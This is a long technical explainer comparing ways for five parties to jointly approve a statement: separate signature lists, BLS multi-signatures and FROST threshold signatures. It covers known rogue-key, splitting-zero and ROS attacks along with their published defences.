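For the rule "D and E, plus any one of G1, G2 and N", step 4 checks that D, E and at least one of the other three are on the list. This takes a line or two of code, and a person could also do it by hand from the names. The parties could also give some members more votes than others. Li, Sonnino and Jovanovic (2023) point out in *Performance of EdDSA and BLS Signatures in Committee-Based Consensus* that threshold signatures do not extend naturally to groups with unequal voting power.

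### Counting parties, not signatures

At least two pieces of security software got step 3 wrong, even though it looks obvious. Both implemented The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates safely, which requires signatures from several keys on important files. CIRCL's *GHSA pwqf 9h7j 7mv8*, an entry in a vulnerability database, describes the flaw in the reference implementation, which counted every valid signature towards the threshold, even when several came from the same key. An attacker with one key could therefore meet the threshold by signing several times. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.12.2.

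A library called tough had the same weakness until version 0.7.1. An attacker could meet the threshold by duplicating one valid signature (NVD, *CVE-2020-15093 Detail*, 2020). In the five-party example, D could have satisfied the rule by signing a false statement and pasting in its signature three times. Both programs used sound cryptography but counted signatures incorrectly.

The specification now requires implementers to count each key once. That is not enough if any of the five parties registers a spare key, since two different keys might then belong to D. The founding document should list the owner of each key, and the program should count owners. A good test suite for the checker would include a list with a repeated signature, a list with signatures from two keys owned by one party, and a list of three valid signatures that lacks a required signer.

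### Standard containers

The parties need a file format that holds one statement and several signatures. One existing option is COSE_Sign, from IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)*, an internet standard for compact binary data. A COSE_Sign file contains header fields, the signed content and an array of signatures. The parties can also store the content separately, for example by publishing the readable statement on a web page and the signatures in a small file beside it.

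Signers of the same COSE_Sign file can use different algorithms. This would help if G1's government and G2's government approved different algorithms, or if one party switched early to the larger signatures that resist quantum computers. Each signer can also add header fields that only its own signature covers, such as the date it signed. A multi-signature would not allow these separate fields, because all its signers must sign identical bytes.

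The second format is the Dead Simple Signing Envelope, or DSSE, which software projects use to sign records of how they built a program. The *DSSE Protocol* (2024) defines the bytes that each party signs as a version label, the length of the content type, the type itself, the length of the content, and the content itself. If the type is a 29-character web address and the content is "hello world", the two lengths are 29 and 11. This gives the parties the purpose label and unambiguous encoding they need anyway.

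DSSE also defines joint approval. An envelope is valid if its signatures pass against at least t of n different trusted keys. The published procedure stops checking once it finds t of them, which works for a plain threshold but not for a veto. If G1, G2 and N came first on the list, the program would stop before reaching D and E, and could reject a result that should pass. A checker for a veto rule has to examine every signature. The DSSE library described in pkg.go.dev's *dsse* (2025) makes this fairly easy because its verification function returns the accepted keys, which a few more lines of code can test against any rule.

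Neither format contains the approval rule. COSE requires the application to specify any unusual rule, and to check that each key belongs to the claimed signer and that the signer has the authority to sign. Both formats let a file include a key identifier, but only as a hint about which key to try. A program that trusted the identifier could credit G2 with a signature that D made.

The main trade-off in the IETF draft *Threshold Signatures in Elliptic Curves* (2020) is that several signatures on one document are simple to create and tell the verifier more than a threshold signature does, but someone has to specify the acceptance criteria separately. If a newspaper's checker accepts any three signatures and a ministry's requires one from G2 or N, one may accept a result that the other rejects. The parties can reduce this risk by publishing a free checking program with the founding document.

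### The Sigstore root

Sigstore, a project that lets software developers sign their releases, already runs a three-of-five arrangement in public. Its users learn which keys belong to Sigstore's servers from files that lead back to one called root.json. According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, the root has five keys, and adding new top-level keys requires signatures from three of them. The five root keys stay offline because anyone who controlled the root could impersonate all of Sigstore's services, and the administrators could not recover without regaining control of it.

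Sigstore's *root-signing* lists the keyholders by name, with their hardware tokens and the dates of their terms. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) says the project picked the first five from different backgrounds, companies and regions, and planned for all five to sign the first root file. Even so, two of the five came from one company, which needed only one more keyholder to reach the threshold. One company can therefore come close to reaching the threshold alone, even when the organisers are trying to prevent it.

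The root file follows The Update Framework and contains the list of keys, a threshold and the signatures. The threshold is a single whole number, so the format does not provide for a veto, and the five parties would have to add their own rule for one.

When Joshua Lock replaced Luke Hinds as a keyholder in July 2022, users' software still trusted the old list of keys. Under The Update Framework, a new root file must carry enough signatures from the old keys to meet the old threshold, and enough from the new keys to meet the new one. Its version number must also be exactly one higher than the previous file's. Software that has missed several changes fetches each version in turn and checks it against the one before.

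The five parties could replace N in the same way, but they should keep every old version available. Sigstore's users mostly want the latest list, while someone who reads a 2027 result in 2032 needs the list that was in force in 2027. The parties could also add the hash of the current list to each result statement.

### What a list does well, and where it falls short

For five signers, a list of separate signatures needs no new cryptography and no joint setup. Li and colleagues note that threshold signatures need complex key generation when no trusted outsider hands out the keys. With a list, each party can use a key it already has and replace it without affecting the others' keys. The parties can sign on different days and in any order, and nobody has to collect partial signatures in real time. If D promises to sign and then stops responding, E and G1 still have complete signatures that they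 can publish under their own names, although two are too few to satisfy the rule.

But a list of separate signatures shows who signed and who did not. If G2's signature is missing from three results in a row, journalists will ask why, even if the official in charge was only on leave. A list also reveals how many signers are needed, which some groups want to keep secret. Boneh and Komlo describe an organisation that splits its web server's key among several machines and does not want attackers to learn how many of them they must break into.

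A signature is also easy to remove from a list. If D, E, G1 and N have signed, D can circulate a copy without G1's signature, and the remaining three will still satisfy a three-of-five rule. Readers might conclude that G1 refused to sign. G1 can prevent this by posting its signature in a public log.

A list also doesn't give readers one stable key to remember. They need five keys and must update their copy whenever a party changes one. As a partial remedy, Poelstra suggests computing a combined key for every set of parties allowed to sign and publishing one hash that covers them all. A three-of-five rule has only ten such sets, but a 15-of-30 rule has about 155 million, which Poelstra considers prohibitive. The hash also changes whenever the membership does. Boneh, Partap and Waters have since designed multi-signatures that verifiers can check with one public key of fixed size (*Accountable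 Multi-Signatures with Constant Size Public Keys*).

Finally, a list of signatures grows with every signer. Three hundred Ed25519 signatures take about 19 kilobytes, which is small enough for a result that people download occasionally. Size matters more for blockchains, which collect signatures from large committees for every block and store them forever. Li and colleagues put the signatures for a 40-member committee at about 2.5 kilobytes as a list, and about 100 bytes with BLS, a scheme that can merge many signatures into one.

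A merged signature is quicker to check than a list of separate signatures only when the group is fairly large, because a single BLS check is slow. In tests for *A Limitlessly Scalable Transaction System* (2021), a threshold version of BLS was faster to check than a plain list only above 37 signers. At 256 signers, according to *JUMBO* (2024), checking a BLS multi-signature is about ten times faster than checking a list. Even then, whoever merges the signatures may have to check each one first. When Li and colleagues ran a blockchain protocol with 60 members, it handled about 60,000 transactions a second with lists but only about 20,000 with BLS, because the member collecting the votes spent so long checking them.

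## How do BLS multi-signatures combine approvals?

Boneh, Lynn and Shacham invented the BLS signature scheme, named after their initials, in 2001. It combines approvals by multiplying the parties' signatures together. Five signatures become one of ordinary length, which a reader checks against the product of the five public keys. The parties can sign without contacting one another.

### Pairings

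BLS needs elliptic curves that come with an extra operation, called a pairing. A pairing takes one element from each of two groups and produces an element of a third. If g generates the first group and h the second, the pairing e satisfies

e(g^a, h^b) = e(g, h)^(ab)

for all whole numbers a and b. So e(g^2, h^3) equals e(g, h)^6, and so do e(g^6, h) and e(g, h^6). It makes no difference which side an exponent is on. Anyone can compute a pairing without knowing the exponents, and can use it to confirm that two elements hide the same exponent without finding out what that exponent is.

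### Signing and checking

1. The signer picks a random private key s and publishes Y = g^s.
2. To sign a message m, the signer hashes it to an element H(m) of the second group and raises that element to the power s. The signature is σ = H(m)^s.
3. A verifier computes H(m) and accepts if e(g, σ) = e(Y, H(m)).

For an honest signature, both sides equal e(g, H(m))^s. A forger would have to work out H(m)^s from g^s and H(m) alone.

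The hash function has to produce elements whose exponents nobody knows. Suppose H(m) were h^k, where k is an ordinary hash of m. Anyone who saw one signature, h^(ks), could compute k and raise the signature to the power 1/k to get h^s. They could then forge a signature on any other message by raising h^s to that message's hash. BLS specifications therefore prescribe special methods for hashing a message to a point on the curve.

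BLS signing uses no nonce, so a signer cannot leak its key by repeating one, as a Schnorr signer can. For the same reason, each key has only one valid signature on each message.

### From five signatures to one

Suppose D, E and N have the private keys 4, 9 and 11 (real ones have up to 77 digits). Their signatures on the same result statement are H(m)^4, H(m)^9 and H(m)^11, which multiply to H(m)^24. Their public keys multiply to g^24. The reader's program checks that e(g, H(m)^24) = e(g^24, H(m)), the same equation it would use for a single signer.

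Multiplying BLS signatures together gives a combined signature no longer than any one of them, just as two numbers multiplied modulo 23 give another number below 23. *BLS Signatures* (Boneh, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification, gives two versions for the usual curve, BLS12-381. One has 48-byte signatures and 96-byte public keys, and the other has the sizes reversed. The draft recommends the version with smaller keys for combined signatures, because the keys soon take more space than the signature as signers are added. With five signers, sending the keys with the signature takes 336 bytes in that version and 528 in the other. A plain list of five Ed25519 signatures and their keys takes 480 bytes, which is less than the BLS version with the shorter signature.

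BLS also saves no time for a group this small. According to the draft, one BLS check takes 2.7 milliseconds on a typical laptop, about as long as 34 checks of ECDSA, a common scheme without pairings.

The five parties gain more from signing independently. In a Schnorr multi-signature, the signers must exchange nonce values before anyone can finish. Boneh, Drijvers and Neven (2018) point out in *BLS Multi-Signatures With Public-Key Aggregation* that Schnorr signers can combine their contributions only while they are signing. Anyone can multiply BLS signatures together, even years later, so D can sign on Monday and G2 on Thursday without needing to know who else will sign.

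As with a list of separate signatures, E and G1 keep complete signatures if D stops responding, but they cannot take them back.

*Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) warns about merging combined signatures that overlap. If one covers D and E and another covers E and N, their product contains E's signature twice and fails the check against the keys of D, E and N. Generally, no one can recover the individual signatures from the product, so an outsider can't remove G1's signature as easily as they could from a list. A coordinator who received G1's signature separately can still divide it out. The parties should keep the individual signatures on file in case of a dispute.

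### The rogue-key attack

Multiplying public keys is unsafe if a party can choose its key after seeing the others'. Suppose G2 has honestly published the key g^30. D picks the number 7 and publishes g^7 divided by G2's key. D can do this without knowing the number 30, because it only needs G2's published key.

The combined key of D and G2 is now g^30 × (g^7 / g^30) = g^7. D knows 7, so it can compute H(m)^7 for any statement m. The check e(g, H(m)^7) = e(g^7, H(m)) succeeds, and readers conclude that D and G2 both signed. D could also divide g^7 by the product of the keys of G1 and G2. Its signature would then pass for the combined signature of all three, a full quorum.

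However, D does not know the private key that matches its own public key. That key is 7 − 30 = −23, which D cannot calculate without knowing 30. D therefore cannot sign for itself, even though it can sign for the pair.

### Proof of possession

The most common defence requires each party, when it registers a public key, to prove that it knows the private key by signing the public key with it. Ristenpart and Yilek, in *The Power of Proofs-of-Possession*, gave the first formal evidence that such proofs stop rogue keys, but also found that the version then in internet standards did not stop them.

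The standard version was vulnerable because it used the same hash function for proofs and ordinary messages. Call D's rogue key K. To register it, D needs H(K)^(7 − 30), which is H(K)^7 divided by H(K)^30. D can compute H(K)^7 itself, and H(K)^30 is G2's ordinary signature on the bytes of K. If D can get G2 to sign those bytes, perhaps as part of a routine test, it can compute the proof. Ristenpart and Yilek fix this by using a separate hash function for proofs, so that an ordinary signature doesn't help D make one.

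This defence requires one extra signature per key and one check of that signature, both repeated whenever a party changes its key. Boneh, Drijvers and Neven consider the requirement hard to enforce and a poor fit for cryptocurrencies. In *Subset-optimized BLS Multi-signature with Key Aggregation*, Baldimtsi, Chalkias and colleagues add that some blockchains change every validator's key at regular intervals and would need new proofs each time. Five institutions that register their keys at a ceremony and rarely change them have neither problem.

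The five do have to make sure that readers' software checks the proofs or relies on someone who has checked them. According to the BLS draft, the fast check for a common message "provides no security against aggregate signature forgery" if any key lacks a valid proof. The founding document should therefore contain the proofs as well as the keys. The five could also copy a precaution from *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which proposes having a quorum certify actions in AI infrastructure. Its verifier reads public keys only from a fixed registry and ignores any that arrive with the signature.

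### Weighting the keys

Boneh, Drijvers and Neven proposed a defence that needs no registration. Whoever combines the signatures hashes the full list of signers' public keys to get a weight for each signer, then raises each signature to the power of its signer's weight before multiplying them together. The verifier does the same with the public keys.

Suppose the weights are 4 for G2 and 9 for D. The combined exponent is then 4 × 30 + 9 × (7 − 30) = 63 − 5 × 30, so D's rogue key no longer cancels G2's, and D would still need to know 30 to sign. D could try a different rogue key designed for these weights, but changing the key changes the list, which changes all the weights.

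The extra work is one exponentiation per signer each time someone combines or checks a signature. Baldimtsi and colleagues found that avoiding it could save 500 signers 150 to 180 milliseconds when combining and 40 to 75 milliseconds when checking. Their variant computes the weights once for a fixed group, after which any subset can sign with the ordinary amount of work. That would suit the five parties, although replacing N would change everyone's weights.

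### Adding the key to the message

In the last defence, each party signs its own public key followed by the statement. D and G2 then sign different messages, so the verifier never multiplies their keys together and the keys cannot cancel. The parties need no proofs or weights, but the verifier can no longer check the signature with only two pairings and must compute one per signer plus one more. Five signers require six pairings, which take about 8 milliseconds at the draft's speeds.

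The draft also describes a basic scheme that rejects any combined signature in which two messages are the same. The parties can't use that scheme here because they want to approve identical bytes.

For a group of five, all three defences are practical. Proof of possession seems the best choice, because the parties will hold a key ceremony anyway and because it is the most widely used of the three.

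### The list of signers

To check a BLS multi-signature, a reader needs to know whose keys to multiply. *Threshold Signatures, Multisignatures and Blind Signatures* (Boldyreva, 2003) therefore defines the output as the message, a description of the signers and the signature. The shortest description is a bitmap with one bit for each party in an agreed order. If the order is D, E, G1, G2, N, then 11001 means that D, E and N signed. In the version with small keys, the signature takes 96 bytes and the five-bit bitmap fits in one more, for a total of 97.

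A reader's program checks the approval as follows:

1. Read the approval rule, the five keys and their proofs of possession from the founding document.
2. Turn the bitmap into names and test them against the rule.
3. Multiply the public keys of the named parties.
4. Hash the exact bytes of the statement and check the pairing equation.

Under the rule "any three, including G2 or N", the bitmap 11001 passes step 2, but 11100 (D, E and G1) fails even if the signature is valid. The cryptography does not enforce the rule, and Boldyreva leaves the choice of acceptable signers to each application. A BLS multi-signature can therefore support vetoes and other special conditions as easily as a list of separate signatures can. A bitmap also prevents one party's signature from being counted three times, because it has only one place for each party.

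Altering the bitmap alone makes verification fail. For example, changing 11001 to 11011 would add G2's key to the product, and the equation would no longer hold.

If the bitmap is missing, an ordinary checking program cannot verify the signature, but a reader can still find out who signed by trying every possible group of signers. Five parties can form only 16 groups of three or more, and a laptop can try them all in a fraction of a second. With several hundred possible signers, the search would become impractical.

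For moderate numbers of groups, Boneh, Drijvers and Neven suggest instead arranging the combined keys of all permitted groups in a tree of hashes. As with Poelstra's approach, readers get one hash that covers all these keys. Each signature then comes with one combined key and a few hashes to show that the key belongs to the tree.

### Threshold BLS

The same equation also works with a single shared key. In Boldyreva's threshold scheme, the group has one group key g^x and one private key x, which is split among the parties by secret sharing. Each party signs by raising H(m) to its share of x. Whoever combines these partial signatures raises each to a publicly known exponent and multiplies the results, which gives H(m)^x.

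For example, let x = 6, and let D, E, G1 and G2 hold the shares 9, 14, 21 and 30. The multipliers for D, E and G1 are 3, −3 and 1, and 3 × 9 − 3 × 14 + 21 = 6. For D, G1 and G2, they are 2, −2 and 1, and 2 × 9 − 2 × 21 + 30 = 6. Both quorums produce H(m)^6.

Every quorum thus produces an identical signature, which doesn't show whether three or five parties were willing to sign. Readers don't need a bitmap or a list of keys, but they can't apply a condition such as "including G2 or N", because the signature shows only that enough parties took part.

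Signing still doesn't require the parties to exchange messages with each other. Each party sends the coordinator one partial signature. The setup makes g raised to each party's share public, so the coordinator can check each partial signature separately with a pairing. If E sends an invalid one, the coordinator can immediately identify E as the source. Boldyreva writes t for the number of dishonest parties the scheme can withstand, so signing takes t + 1 parties. Her proof requires fewer than half of the group to be dishonest. With five parties, it allows two dishonest ones, which matches a three-of-five rule.

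### What is proved

The security proofs for BLS multi-signatures assume an attacker who controls every party except one and can ask the honest party to sign any messages the attacker chooses. The proofs show that this attacker cannot produce a valid joint signature that names the honest party on a message that party never signed.

The proofs assume that the computational Diffie-Hellman problem, or a close relative called co-CDH, is hard. Roughly, this means that nobody can find H(m)^s given only g^s and H(m), although a large quantum computer could. The proofs also treat the hash function as if it returned truly random values, which is a standard idealisation.

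*Tightly Secure Non-Interactive BLS Multi-Signatures* (Bacho and Wagner, 2024) compares how much security these proofs guarantee. If the underlying problem has 128-bit strength and the honest party has issued about a billion signatures, the usual proof guarantees only 98 bits. The loss grows with the number of signatures, so by the same arithmetic the guarantee is about 118 bits for a party that has signed a thousand results. Earlier work had shown that current proof techniques cannot avoid this loss for BLS. Bacho and Wagner avoid it by changing the scheme slightly so that each signer holds two keys and uses one or the other depending on the message. These signatures still combine with ordinary BLS ones.

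The security proof for weighted keys is looser. Its loss grows with the square of the number of hashes the attacker computes, so a 128-bit guarantee would be gone after 2^64 hashes. Proofs in the algebraic group model are tighter, but they assume that an attacker can make new group elements only by combining those it has already seen. Baldimtsi and colleagues rely on this model for their variant with one-time weights. With many signers, they also need an assumption about the difficulty of finding subsets of random numbers with a given sum, but five parties form so few subsets that the proof doesn't need it. None of these gaps corresponds to a known attack on BLS, but they are a reason to prefer proofs of possession over weights when either would work.

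### Ethereum

The blockchain Ethereum is by far the largest user of BLS multi-signatures. Its validators put down deposits and vote on new blocks, and 975,088 of them were active on 6 January 2026 (The Block, *Ethereum staking sees institutional return as validator exit queue collapses*, 2026). Separate 64-byte signatures from all of them would take up about 62 megabytes.

Bacho and Wagner report that Ethereum uses the version with proofs of possession. The money at stake gives attackers a strong incentive to find flaws, so Ethereum's years of operation are good evidence that the underlying mathematics is sound. They are weaker evidence about a checking program that five institutions might commission for themselves.

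Efficient signature checking can also help attackers. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents designs for blockchain programs that bribe validators. These programs can use combined signatures to confirm that many validators voted as instructed before paying them.

### Faults in the software

In *0*, Nguyen (2021) found bugs in four BLS libraries, all involving the number zero. If a private key is zero, both the public key and the signature are the group's identity element, which acts like the number 1 in multiplication. That signature is valid for every message. The py_ecc library tried to reject the zero key but checked for only one of the several encodings that the rest of the program accepted, and the herumi library did not check at all. Ethereum's bug bounty programme paid Nguyen $35,000 for these and other findings.

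Nguyen then found an attack that gets past even a correct check. Suppose D and E secretly agree on the private keys 12 and −12. Both keys look normal, and both parties can prove possession. But their public keys, g^12 and g^(−12), multiply to the identity, so they cancel out in any product that contains both. If N signs a statement alone, its signature passes as a joint signature by D, E and N.

This "splitting zero" attack ruins the signature as evidence, since D and E could later show that anybody could have added their names. It does not let them approve anything they could not have approved by signing, and it does not contradict the security proofs, which protect only honestly generated keys. Nguyen notes that finding a set of keys whose product is the identity is a hard problem in a large registry. Five keys form only 26 groups of two or more, so the parties can multiply the keys in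 every group at the key ceremony and reject the keys if any product is the identity.

Hofmeier, Raguso and colleagues (2025) wrote in *One For All* that the draft had no protection against this attack. The current version has partial protection: it rejects a signature if the combined key for a message is the identity. This catches D and E when they act as a pair, but not when they add themselves to N's signature on the same statement, because the combined key is then N's own.

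Hofmeier and colleagues also built formal models of combined signatures and used them to examine SANA, a published protocol for checking the software on large numbers of devices. SANA had a security proof, but their automated tool found attacks that work when certain unstated assumptions about the devices' setup do not hold. The flaws were in how the protocol authorised requests. The researchers consider BLS combined signatures hard to use correctly, partly because each implementer has to choose a defence against rogue keys and some checks happen outside the signature library.

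Some software also skips a check that the signature lies in the right part of the curve. According to the draft, the pairing can behave unpredictably without this check and may allow forgeries. The draft's list of implementations includes two, from Chia and Dfinity, that did not appear to make the check.

### The state of the specification

BLS still has no finished internet specification. The current draft, version 07, is dated 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027 unless its authors renew it. It comes from a research group of the Internet Research Task Force, the IETF's sister organisation, and is intended for informational status, so even the final text would not be an internet standard. The June 2022 version expired that December, and version 06 did not follow until November 2025.

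Changes between versions of the draft can affect stored keys. The draft derives a private key from a secret seed and a value called a salt, and the usual salt has changed. If a party restores its key from the seed using software with a different salt, it will get a different key and its signatures will fail. The founding document should therefore state the draft version, the salt, the choice of small keys or small signatures, and the draft's full identifier for the scheme, which also records the defence against rogue keys.

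## How does FROST turn a quorum's approvals into one signature?

FROST is a threshold version of the Schnorr signature. Any three of the five parties can use it to produce a single signature under the group key, and software that checks ordinary Ed25519 signatures will accept it. The signature takes 64 bytes and the group key 32, no matter how many parties sign. The parties have to set up a shared key beforehand, and each signer has to send the coordinator two messages, whereas BLS signers send only one.

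FROST stands for Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold. Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg published the design in 2020. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) turned it into an internet specification, usually cited as RFC 9591.

### Shamir secret sharing

FROST splits the group's private key with a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any two members of a group recover the key, we draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key and give each member a different point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two members can reconstruct it and see where it crosses the axis. One member alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

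The arithmetic is modulo a prime. In a toy example modulo 101, suppose the key is 42 and the line is f(x) = 42 + 17x. Signers 1, 2 and 3 receive the signing shares f(1) = 59, f(2) = 76 and f(3) = 93.

A quorum can recover the key by multiplying each member's share by a number called its Lagrange weight and adding the results. Signer i's weight is the product of j/(j − i) over every other signer j in the quorum, so it depends only on who takes part. For signers 1 and 3, the weights are 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2 and 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2. Dividing by 2 modulo 101 means multiplying by 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 1 modulo 101. The weights are therefore 3 × 51 = 153, which is 52 modulo 101, and −51, which is 50. Applying them to the shares gives 52 × 59 + 50 × 93 = 7,718, which is 42 modulo 101, the key. Signers 1 and 2 would use the weights 2 and −1 instead, and 2 × 59 − 76 is also 42.

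A three-of-five rule uses a formula with a squared term, because three points determine its curve. The threshold BLS example in the previous section used f(x) = 6 + 2x + x², which gives D, E, G1 and G2 the shares 9, 14, 21 and 30. N's share would be 41. The multipliers in that example were Lagrange weights. Any two parties who pool their shares still learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits exactly one such curve through their two points.

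If the parties recovered the key this way each time they signed, whoever computed the sum could afterwards sign anything alone. FROST instead applies the weights inside the partial signatures, so nobody ever computes the key.

### The two rounds

A single Schnorr signer computes z = r + cs, where r is the nonce, c the challenge and s the private key. If the signers' nonces add up to r and their weighted shares add up to s, then their partial signatures add up to z. FROST works as follows:

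1. Each signer picks two secret nonces, d and e, and sends the coordinator the commitments g^d and g^e. This is the first round.
2. The coordinator chooses the quorum and sends each member the statement and the full list of commitments.
3. Each signer checks the statement and confirms that its own commitments are on the list. It then hashes the group key, the statement, the list and its own number to get its binding factor b. Its effective nonce is d + b·e.
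4. Each signer works out everyone's binding factor in the same way, and multiplies g^d · (g^e)^b over all the signers to get R. It hashes R, the group key and the statement to get the challenge c.
5. Each signer returns the partial signature d + b·e + c × (its weight) × (its share), and deletes both nonces. This completes the second round.
6. The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get z, checks (R, z) against the group key and publishes it.

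This toy case uses signers 1 and 3 and a challenge of 10. In a real run, the hash function would produce the binding factors and the challenge.

| | Signer 1 | Signer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing share | 59 | 93 |
| Lagrange weight | 52 | 50 |
| Nonces d and e | 5 and 8 | 11 and 2 |
| Binding factor | 7 | 9 |
| Effective nonce | 5 + 7 × 8 = 61 | 11 + 9 × 2 = 29 |
| Partial signature | 61 + 10 × 52 × 59, which leaves 37 | 29 + 10 × 50 × 93, which leaves 69 |

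The partial signatures add up to 106, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 101. Someone who held the whole key and used the nonce 61 + 29 = 90 would compute 90 + 10 × 42 = 510, which also leaves 5. A reader therefore can't tell from the signature that two people made it.

The coordinator can also check signer 1's contribution separately. The coordinator knows g^5, g^8 and g^59 but not their exponents, and tests whether g^37 equals g^5 · (g^8)^7 · (g^59)^(10 × 52). The test would have failed if signer 1 had sent 38.

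Anyone could find a key modulo 101 by trying every value. With Ed25519, the modulus is slightly more than 2^252, a number with 76 digits.

The first round does not depend on the statement, so the parties can send their commitments, even a large supply of them, before the evaluation runs. Once they have read the score, each needs only one exchange with the coordinator to approve it. However, they cannot sign as independently as with BLS, because each partial signature depends on who else is in the quorum. In the three-of-five example, E's weight is −3 when it signs with D and G1 but 6 when it signs with G1 and G2. If D drops out after E has signed, E has to produce a new partial signature with a new nonce.

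### Why each signer needs two nonces

Having each signer commit to one nonce would be simpler, but it is unsafe when the parties run many signing sessions in parallel. It works if they finish each signature before starting the next. Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues showed this in *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures* for the two-round Schnorr multi-signatures that existed at the time. Nick, Ruffing and Seurin estimate in *MuSig2* that the attack takes about 2^39 steps if the attacker can open 128 sessions at once, which is practical on ordinary hardware.

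Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues, in *On the (in)security of ROS*, found a much faster attack, which takes its name from the mathematical problem it solves. Suppose D and E want to forge a third approval from G1, and each signer uses a single nonce:

1. D and E open 253 sessions with G1, all on statements that G1 is happy to sign. G1 sends a nonce commitment for each.
2. For each session, D and E prepare two alternative nonces of their own. These lead to two different challenges, and they can decide later which to use.
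3. They give each session a multiplier. If the two challenges in the first session are 20 and 23, they divide by 3, so that switching from one to the other adds 1 to a running total. They choose the next multiplier so that switching adds 2, then 4, then 8 and so on.
4. Using the same multipliers, they combine G1's 253 commitments into one value, R*. They hash R* with the group key and the false statement to get the challenge that the forgery needs.
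5. They choose one alternative in each session so that the total equals this challenge. They can always do so, because the sessions work like the digits of a binary number, and 253 binary digits can express any number in the range.
6. G1 completes all 253 sessions. D and E apply the multipliers to its partial signatures and add them up, which gives them G1's partial signature on the false statement. They add their own and have a valid joint signature.

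G1 has followed the rules throughout and has seen only statements it approved. Benhamouda and colleagues tested the method on blind Schnorr signatures, a related scheme in which the signer doesn't see the message, and produced a forgery within seconds using 256 sessions. *Dimensional eROSion* (Joux, Loss and Santato, 2025) cut this to 192 sessions. The attack also works on the first version of FROST, from January 2020. Komlo and Goldberg changed the signing procedure on 19 July 2020, so it isn't safe to build software from the earlier text.

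Two nonces prevent the attack because G1's binding factor depends on the whole list of commitments. If D or E switches to another nonce, G1's effective nonce changes too. That changes R* and the challenge the attackers were trying to match, so they can't fix their target before choosing their nonces.

One nonce multiplied by a binding factor would not be enough because, as Nick and colleagues point out, an attacker can cancel the factor. If G1 answered with b·r plus the challenge term, D and E could divide the answer by b. The nonce term would then be r whatever b was, and they could run the attack on the challenges divided by b. With d + b·e, dividing by b gives d/b + e, which still varies with b.

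Each unused commitment sent in advance counts as an open session. Five institutions that approve a few results a month will never hold 192 signing meetings at once, but a party that deposited 200 commitments for convenience would still be exposed under the single-nonce design, even if it only ever signed one statement at a time.

### MuSig2, when everyone must sign

If every party must approve, MuSig2 also produces one signature, and its setup is simpler because each party generates its own key pair without joint key generation. Anyone can then combine the public keys, using the same kind of hashed weights that can protect BLS against rogue keys.

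Signing takes two rounds and also uses several nonces per signer, combined using a hash. The output is an ordinary Schnorr signature under the combined key. Nick and colleagues prove the scheme secure with four nonces per signer, or with two if we accept the algebraic group model, the idealisation that some BLS proofs also use.

To use MuSig2 for a three-of-five rule, the parties would have to publish a combined key for each of the ten possible groups of three, and the key that verifies a signature would reveal who signed.

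*On the Existential and Strong Unforgeability of Multi-Signatures* (Navot, 2025) reports that the Bitcoin Core project's cryptography library added MuSig2 in 2025. It also describes a vulnerability in MuSig2's predecessor, MuSig, in which signers exchange hashes of their nonce commitments, then the commitments themselves, then partial signatures. They can safely exchange the hashes before they know the message, but if they also exchange the commitments early, an attacker with a laptop can forge signatures in less than a second. Exchanging commitments early is safe in FROST and MuSig2, so a programmer who carried that practice over to MuSig would make it insecure.

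### Building a veto into the key

Shamir's method treats all shareholders alike, but the parties can give D a veto by splitting the private key into two parts that add up to it. D holds one part alone, and the other four hold shares of the second.

In the toy case, the key 42 could be split into 30 + 12. D keeps 30. The others share 12 using the line 12 + 17x, so E, G1, G2 and N receive 29, 46, 63 and 80. Any two of them can jointly use the 12. For E and G2, in positions 1 and 3, the weights are again 52 and 50, and 52 × 29 + 50 × 63 = 4,658, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 101.

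All the signers use the same challenge. D's partial signature is its effective nonce plus 30 times the challenge, with no Lagrange weight. E and G2 use the Lagrange weights for their pair. The three partial signatures add up to a normal signature under the key 42. Benhamouda and colleagues describe the same addition in an older threshold scheme, where the private key is the sum of the parties' separate parts. The approval rule is now "D plus any two others". Without D, the other four can compute only 12, and they can learn nothing about 42 from it.

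The same approach works for the rule "any three, including G2 or N". G2 and N would each hold a copy of the first part of the key, and all five parties would share the second part under an ordinary three-of-five scheme. D, E and G1 could together use the second part but would lack the first. G2 would have the first part but would need two other parties to use the second. If both G2 and N sign, only one of them should add the first part's contribution.

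D must prove that it knows its part of the key before the others accept that part, or it could use a rogue-key attack to take over the whole group key. The group key is the product of the two parts' public keys, so the founding document should list both and explain who holds each part. The final signature alone doesn't show whether the veto exists.

RFC 9591 assumes that all the shares lie on one curve, so it does not cover this arrangement. The parties would need modified software and a specialist to review it. For most groups, a list of separate signatures is an easier way to enforce a veto.

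### What RFC 9591 covers

RFC 9591 gives exact procedures and byte formats for both rounds, along with test data for checking implementations. It was finished in June 2024, whereas BLS still lacks a finished specification, but RFC 9591 is not an official internet standard either.

The document supports five combinations of curve and hash function. It recommends one based on the ristretto255 group, but the Ed25519 version would suit the five parties better because readers' software can already check its signatures.

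An ordinary Ed25519 signer derives its nonce from its private key and the message. If a FROST signer did this, the other signers could recover its key share, so RFC 9591 requires fresh random nonces. To make a nonce, each signer hashes 32 random bytes with its key share, which gives some protection if the random number generator is predictable.

The specification also requires the whole statement as input, unless the parties decide to hash it first. They should not hash it, because each party's signing program needs the full text to check what it is signing. Connolly and colleagues recommend such checks so that signers do not approve whatever the coordinator sends.

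RFC 9591 leaves key generation to other documents, except for an appendix in which one trusted dealer hands out the shares. It does not specify how the parties should choose the quorum or agree on which algorithms to use, and it offers no protection against quantum computers.

The coordinator never receives a secret. D could act as coordinator, and if it cheated, it could at most delay or block a signature alone. The signers can also work without a coordinator by sending every message to each other.

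### When a signer fails

Every party the coordinator includes in a session has to finish it. If one stops responding or sends a wrong number, the session produces no signature. Inviting all five parties therefore makes failure more likely. As with threshold BLS, readers also could not see that more than three took part.

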